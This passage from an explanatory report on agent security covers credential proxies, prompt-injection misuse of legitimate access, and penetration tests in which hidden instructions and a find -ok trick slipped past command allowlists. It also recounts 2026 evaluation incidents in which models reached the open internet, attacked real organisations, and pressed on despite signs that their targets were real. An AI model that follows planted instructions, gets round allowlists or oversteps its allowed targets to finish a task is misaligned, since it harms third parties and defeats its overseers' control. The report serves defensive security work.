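The proxy has to decrypt a request to read and change it, so the agent's programs must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real server's. Some programs reject it. Decrypting requests also lets the proxy enforce limits that a service doesn't offer. Railway had no token that could change only domains, but a proxy could have forwarded PocketOS's domain requests and blocked `volumeDelete`. It would have had to read the body of each request to tell them apart, because GraphQL services usually receive every kind of operation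 at the same address.

### Misuse of legitimate access

Neither a short-lived token nor a proxy stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. Suppose somebody has planted a comment in a file that Maria's agent reads. The comment tells the agent to open the database to the internet "so that monitoring works", and the agent adds this to its storage change. The action is permitted, so the proxy attaches a valid token and logs an ordinary pull request, and the attacker never needs the secret. Tom might notice the extra line, or the company might have an automatic check that rejects databases open to the internet.

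Because the agent can't apply changes, the attack reaches production only if review fails. Its read access isn't subject to that review. If the `infra` files contain a password, the agent could copy it into the description of its pull request. An allowlist of hosts may not stop a leak, since a request to a permitted host can carry data in its URL.

Thakker looks for agents that combine private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out, because a single malicious email or ticket can then cause a leak. He recommends that once an agent has read untrusted text, a person approve anything it sends out and any action with serious consequences. For an agent that reads customers' emails all day, that could bring back approval fatigue.

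Agents with valid credentials can also run up large bills. In the costliest agent incident Thakker had seen in the past year, agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. He doesn't name the company. At a steady rate, that is almost $14,000 an hour, so a $1,000 spending cap would have ended the session after about four minutes.

Revoking the agent's credentials may not end an attack, because instructions the attacker planted can survive into the next session, as they can in Cowork's mounted folders. The company also has to clean everything the agent could write to, including its memory, shared configuration files and reply templates.

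### How credential proxies fail

A proxy that hides a credential from the agent but attaches it to any request still lets the agent do whatever the credential permits. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, as Thakker points out. A proxy with an account-wide Railway token and no limits on which actions it allows would have forwarded the deletion request in the PocketOS incident.

Companies also weaken proxies by sharing one credential among several agents. That credential has to permit everything any of them needs, so a ticket-sorting agent that shares it with Maria's agent could open infrastructure changes unless the proxy blocks them. The git server would record both agents under one name, and the company couldn't revoke one agent's access at the server without cutting off the other.

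Some proxies pass the caller's token to the next service, which may pass it on again. Each service that receives the token can leak it. Requesting a new token for each service avoids this.

A proxy on the same computer as the agent can keep secrets from it if a sandbox or virtual machine separates the two. Claude Code's network proxy, for example, runs outside the sandbox. Without such separation, Thakker is right that storing secrets on the agent's host only moves them, because a program can normally read files that belong to its own user account, and sometimes the memory of that account's other programs. Pirch and colleagues found a similar weakness in all four agent systems they examined, where the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed untrusted input. Keeping secrets on a separate machine protects them better, because an agent that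 breaks out of its sandbox still doesn't reach them.

Even a well-designed proxy concentrates risk, since it can obtain credentials for every agent it serves. If the proxy stops working, so do the agents. An intruder who takes it over gets all of their access, so the proxy needs least privilege too.

### Access found in penetration tests

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two tests that they and others at IBM Research carried out on proprietary agent systems in 2025. In both, the testers found a way to run any command in the agent's container, which gave access to far more than the task needed.

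The first system was an assistant that helps developers fix bugs reported on GitHub. A repository's owner starts it by adding a tag to a bug report, but anyone can write a report on a public repository. The testers hid instructions inside a link with no visible text, which the model receives even though it doesn't appear on the page.

The developers had limited the assistant to a list of approved commands. One was `find`, which searches for files, and they had banned its `-exec` option because it can start other programs. The testers instead used the `-ok` option, which does the same thing after asking for confirmation, and they supplied the confirmation automatically. They then connected the container to their own server and typed commands into the container. It could reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories using the assistant, so a bug report in one project could expose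 another project's code.

The second system let users build their own agents and run Python code on the provider's servers. The container did not limit outgoing connections. The testers found certificates, environment variables that pointed to internal services, and leftover data from earlier sessions, which might have belonged to other users.

The developers of the GitHub assistant told the testers that a user who tags a report consents to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But an owner couldn't give informed consent to instructions that the page didn't display. The existing monitoring didn't help either, because the commands came from a trusted internal service and looked normal.

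Eykholt and colleagues recommend running the agent's code under an account with few permissions, removing secrets from the container and allowing connections only to listed destinations. They also want access to depend on who is asking, which repository the task concerns and how sensitive the data is. The token in Maria's case follows this advice because it gives access only to `infra`. A storage credential limited in the same way would have kept the assistant out of other projects' code.

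Two tests are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and IBM doesn't name the products. The researchers also examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it was in February 2026. It still typically ran with its user's full privileges, and its main session had no sandbox by default.

NVIDIA reports the same kinds of failure, but not how many agents it tested or how often its attacks worked. Its testers often succeeded by telling the agent that they were administrators or were debugging it. Strict network limits slowed the testers down by forcing them to do everything through the agent, which sometimes began refusing. NVIDIA recommends keeping permanent secrets away from agents. When a task needs a credential, it recommends issuing a short-lived, narrowly scoped token, preferably through a broker (a service that creates such tokens on request), and revoking it when the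 task ends.

### What the safeguards cost

Goel measured the effect of four simple defences. The table gives the results of ten runs without each defence and ten with it.

| Problem | Defence | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the shell when file tools are enough | Fewer tools | 4 → 0 | 7 → 6 | +36 seconds |
| Agent follows planted instructions | Content filter | 9 → 5 | 10 → 10 | +3,219 seconds |
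| Environment variables contain secrets | Remove the secrets | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 | +23 seconds |
| Pipeline script leaks secrets | Check scripts against a policy | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 | −208 seconds |

Removing the secrets was among the fastest defences. The content filter was by far the slowest, because the agent kept retrying when the filter removed text. Checking scripts saved time because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls. Goel doesn't specify whether the times are totals for ten runs or averages for one.

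Zero failures in ten runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. Unlike the agent in Goel's tasks, Maria's agent needs its credential to use the git server, so her company can't simply delete the credential. A proxy would let the agent use the server without holding the credential, but Goel didn't test one.

Goel also rated six types of safeguard by judgement:

| Safeguard | Security | Autonomy | Usability | Delay |
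|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Sandbox | High | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |
| Rules on which tools an agent may use | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium |
| Scoped tokens | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |
| Input checks | Low to medium | High | High | Low |
| Output filters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Low |

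The experiment didn't test human approval, sandboxes or scoped tokens, so their ratings are based only on argument. The high security rating for human approval seems too high for everyday prompts, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked so few dangerous commands. The rating is more plausible for a rare decision made with good information, such as Tom's review of one pull request with its plan attached.

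Scoped tokens and human approval also protect against different failures. An agent can't apply changes with a token that lacks permission to do so, even if Tom is careless. The token doesn't stop the agent from proposing a harmful change, but Tom may catch it.

### Government guidance on credentials and approval

The joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners supports most of this design. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency and a co-author, announced it on 1 May 2026. The guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of approved agents. Services should refuse any agent or key that isn't on the register.

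The agencies want companies to replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done. An agent should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. A central service should check identity and permission for every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission that the system checked only at startup. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

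The guidance says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. A person should approve actions for which a mistake would do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and giving agents no write access to logs. In Maria's case, the proxy writes the log outside the agent's sandbox, so a hijacked agent can't erase the record of its refused attempts.

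The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would exclude Maria's agent, since work on a production database is risky and sensitive. But the advice on approving critical deletions suggests that the agencies expect some companies to use agents for riskier tasks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. One of these standards, SPIFFE, issues cryptographic identities to running programs, much like the certificate that identified Maria's agent. They also asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The worked design avoids that problem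 because its task is narrow, but an agent that investigates unfamiliar faults may need access that nobody listed in advance.

In August, NIST published *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a blog post on agent identity. The Japanese technology site @IT summarises it in *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. NIST warns of approval fatigue and advises against giving agents a user's own credentials, because that makes it unclear who acted. As an alternative, it describes a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions beforehand and the system stops the agent if it leaves that range. The permissions for task 881 work similarly. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

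Ten principles followed on 27 October, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for agents with identities of their own, traceable to whoever launched them, and for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved when the stakes rise. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments after the principles came out. (NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI", because of an executive order.)

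None of this binds companies. The joint guidance consists of recommendations, with a disclaimer that the material is general in nature. NIST has so far produced a draft, blog posts and a summary of comments for its project, and plans to finish with a practice guide that shows example systems. A company could still make the recommendations binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

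## Test environments that reached live systems in 2026

Even when a contract requires a supplier to use particular safeguards, somebody has to check that they work. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had reached the open internet from test environments built by a contractor and had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Neither company had noticed that the environments had internet access.

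The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of information on another machine in a simulated network. AI companies use them before releasing a model to learn how well it can carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore ran the models without the classifiers that block such attacks in its released products. The contractor was Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several AI companies.

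### A simulation with internet access

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines did have access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic had kept the tests away from its own sensitive systems and its customers' data, but the isolation that should have protected everyone else failed.

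Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach before publishing its account on 30 July had not detected anything.

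In August, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | Runs | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Access to several hundred rows of one organisation's production data; some records deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A malicious software package ran on 15 systems; access to a security company's database |
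| Internal research model | 1 | Access to one company's systems; the model stopped once it concluded they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Access to a third party's machine and one person's personal information |

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the first three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

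Before July, Anthropic had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts after the tests. This was unlikely to catch incidents as rare as the first three, which involved six of the 141,006 runs. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six, and one who read 10% would have had a 47% chance. A connection test would have been much more likely to find the problem, because the connection was open whether or not a model used it.

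Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from training and from evaluations unrelated to cyberattacks. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic says the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, which does not rule out less severe ones.

### Configuration and the models' behaviour

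In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). In September it withdrew part of that judgement. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carried on, assuming the company was part of the exercise. In later experiments, Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

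Both explanations can be true. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is hard to dispute, since a model can't attack a company it can't contact. A better-behaved model might also have stopped. The research model did stop, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, so its good behaviour is a poor substitute for isolation.

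### The same contractor at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from Irregular's environments. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August, and Meta disclosed a similar case the next day.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 July | 4 August | 5 August |
| How it came to light | Its own review of transcripts | Notice from Irregular | Not given in its statement |
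| Reported effect | Three organisations, later a fourth | One website and its data | One company, whose internal systems the model changed |
| Explanation | A misunderstanding between the two companies | A misconfigured test environment | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" |

The effect listed for Meta comes from unnamed sources quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Those sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces from CNN, Meta confirmed that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems.

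Meta attributed the mistake to the contractor. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic's approach is more useful for preventing a repeat, because a company that commissions a test can always check the environment itself. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) likewise questioned Meta's own containment and monitoring, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

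Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's engineers gave a fictional company a name that matched a real but little-known web domain. Their usual check for such overlaps missed it. In a handful of runs, models went after the real domain, although their instructions listed the simulated target's internal addresses.

Irregular maintains that the companies' disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. Anthropic's account supports him, since it describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. A shared cause also means that one contractor's mistake weakened the tests of at least three AI companies at once.

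### Who checks a contractor's environment

Using a contractor split the knowledge needed to notice the problem between two companies. Anthropic knew what its prompt told the model about the network, and Irregular controlled the machines. Either company could have found the mismatch between the prompt and the network by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment. Anthropic lists checks that both could have made, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and reading the network logs more thoroughly. Casar asked whether anyone had collected those logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

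Time pressure may have contributed to tests reaching live systems. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which involves thousands of simulations or more. It also varies the settings between experiments, and some tests need internet access to be realistic. One party could therefore think an open connection was deliberate while the other thought it was impossible. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and agree on it with the customer.

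Anthropic had been strengthening its security since April, when it began moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

It would be sensible for the contractor to test the boundary and for the AI company to repeat the test with its own script before supplying a model, because the second script may catch faults that the first misses. After a failure, an outside investigator can then examine both companies' records. Anthropic has given this job to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR had started.

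METR also runs evaluations, so the same doubts apply to its environments. On 31 August, METR (2026) said an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and it promised a fuller account. The initial scan offers limited reassurance, because Anthropic's first scan missed an incident.

### Pauses and restarts

By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed its internal and external cyber evaluations under new rules. It had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed, but some environments stayed closed until a person could review them.

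| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic stops all cyber evaluations |
| By 4 August | Irregular pauses the affected evaluations; OpenAI announces a review of its outside testing |
| By 31 August | Anthropic restarts evaluations and most of the paused training, with added monitoring |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the fourth incident and an eight-week agreement with METR |

During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model probes its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes and found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a breach of an outside system.

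Casar wanted more, including the logs and an answer on whether Anthropic would hold back training runs until METR had finished, as OpenAI had done with its largest planned run while it checked its safeguards. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

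### Testing forbidden connections before a run

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before each evaluation. The environment should allow one outside connection, to the model's API. A simple test, with details invented here, runs a script from the place where the agent's commands will run:

| Connection to try | Expected result |
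|---|---|
| The model's API | Works |
| A test server on the internet, by name | Fails |
| The same server, by its numeric address | Fails |
| The contractor's office network | Fails |
| The simulated target | Works |

The two connections that should work matter as much as the others, because a broken script would make every connection fail and the environment would look isolated. The tester should also own the outside server, so that its log can confirm that nothing arrived. The last row is included because Anthropic warns that agents often look for another way to complete a task when a target is offline or the task is impossible, which can take them outside the exercise.

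The test has to run again whenever the configuration changes, and it covers only the connections that someone thought to list. Anthropic therefore also wants partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Irregular says fictional names also need rechecking before each run, because someone may have registered a matching domain since the last one.

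The prompt should state the limits too. Anthropic recommends an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than telling the model it has no access. If that statement is false, the model has a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The instruction applies however the environment is configured, though the model may not obey it.

### Monitoring from outside the sandbox

Irregular compares detecting the harmful behaviour to finding a needle in "a highly suspicious haystack". The models are supposed to carry out attacks, so they constantly set off ordinary security tools. The harmful behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

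This problem is much more serious for a monitor that has to judge whether an attack is legitimate than for one that only has to check where traffic goes. In a test without internet access, any connection to a public address is an error, regardless of why the model made it. The monitor should record traffic at the edge of the environment, where the agent can't alter the record and a virtual machine can't hide the activity. Cowork's virtual machine hid its activity from companies' security software.

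Monitors that rely on a model's account of its actions are less dependable. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. However, Anthropic was testing its own products on incidents it already knew about, so the live monitors may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

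Monitoring helped shorten an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute deliberately gave agents internet access in an evaluation that began on 25 July, and some used outside accounts and services without permission. OpenAI reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. Detection took three days, perhaps partly because some outside traffic was legitimate.

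### Credentials and a way to stop

Any credential inside a test environment should be useless elsewhere, like a password that opens only a simulated database. The key for the model's API works elsewhere, so Anthropic tells partners to keep it outside the environment, for example in a credential proxy. Outside attackers stole such a key from METR in March and used a substantial amount of its credits.

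Both the agent and the operator need a way to end the run. In the January incident, the model tried eight times to exit after accidentally making its task impossible, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. The exit didn't work, and the model then looked for other ways to finish. A tester could have found this fault by asking the agent to give up during a trial run.

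The operator has to be able to stop a run even if the agent ignores the command, so the stop mechanism should cut the network and halt the machine from outside. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Someone alerted in the first hour and able to stop the run would have prevented most of that activity.

### Airlock: a separate machine for the supervisor

These checks depend on supervising software that the agent can't change. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting that software in its own virtual machine. The researchers, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, released the design in November 2026. It uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the computer that hosts them.

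The agent runs in one such machine and the supervisor in the other. The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own, so every file request and connection goes to the supervisor, which checks it against the user's rules. The supervisor also acts as a credential proxy, so the agent holds only fake credentials. Even if the agent takes over its whole machine, including the kernel, it can still reach anything outside only through the supervisor.

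The supervisor also sends its log to a ledger on another service, where nobody can change earlier entries. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has recorded it. An attacker who takes over the supervisor can therefore add false entries but can't erase the record of earlier connections.

Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each, with the supervisor and agent in one virtual machine and then in two:

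| Measurement | One machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a whole task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds (+7%) |
| Part spent on local work | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds (+33%) |
| Whole task with the ledger on | not applicable | 95.0 seconds (+11%) |

Users would notice little of the extra local work because waiting for the model takes up more than 70% of each task. Moving large amounts of data between the two machines slows down the most, with throughput falling by 51% to 70%. The 7% is a rough figure, since the agent takes a different number of steps each time, and disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

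No processor with the features the design needs was on sale, so they measured speed on a small development board that imitates those features in software. They expect real hardware to be faster, but nobody has tested that.

Airlock's guarantees depend on the processor, its firmware and all the software in the supervisor's machine being sound. That software is large because it includes a full Linux kernel. The design doesn't cover physical attacks or close every hidden channel between the agent and the host. It also can't stop an agent from misusing a service that the rules permit, as in the leak from Cowork through Anthropic's own address.

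Airlock also depends on the user to write the right rules, and the rules were the weak point in Irregular's environments. If Irregular had listed the whole internet as permitted, Airlock would have enforced that rule. But Airlock can give an outside party signed evidence of which software and rules are in force. An AI company could use this evidence to check a contractor's network rules before a test begins, instead of relying on the contractor's description.
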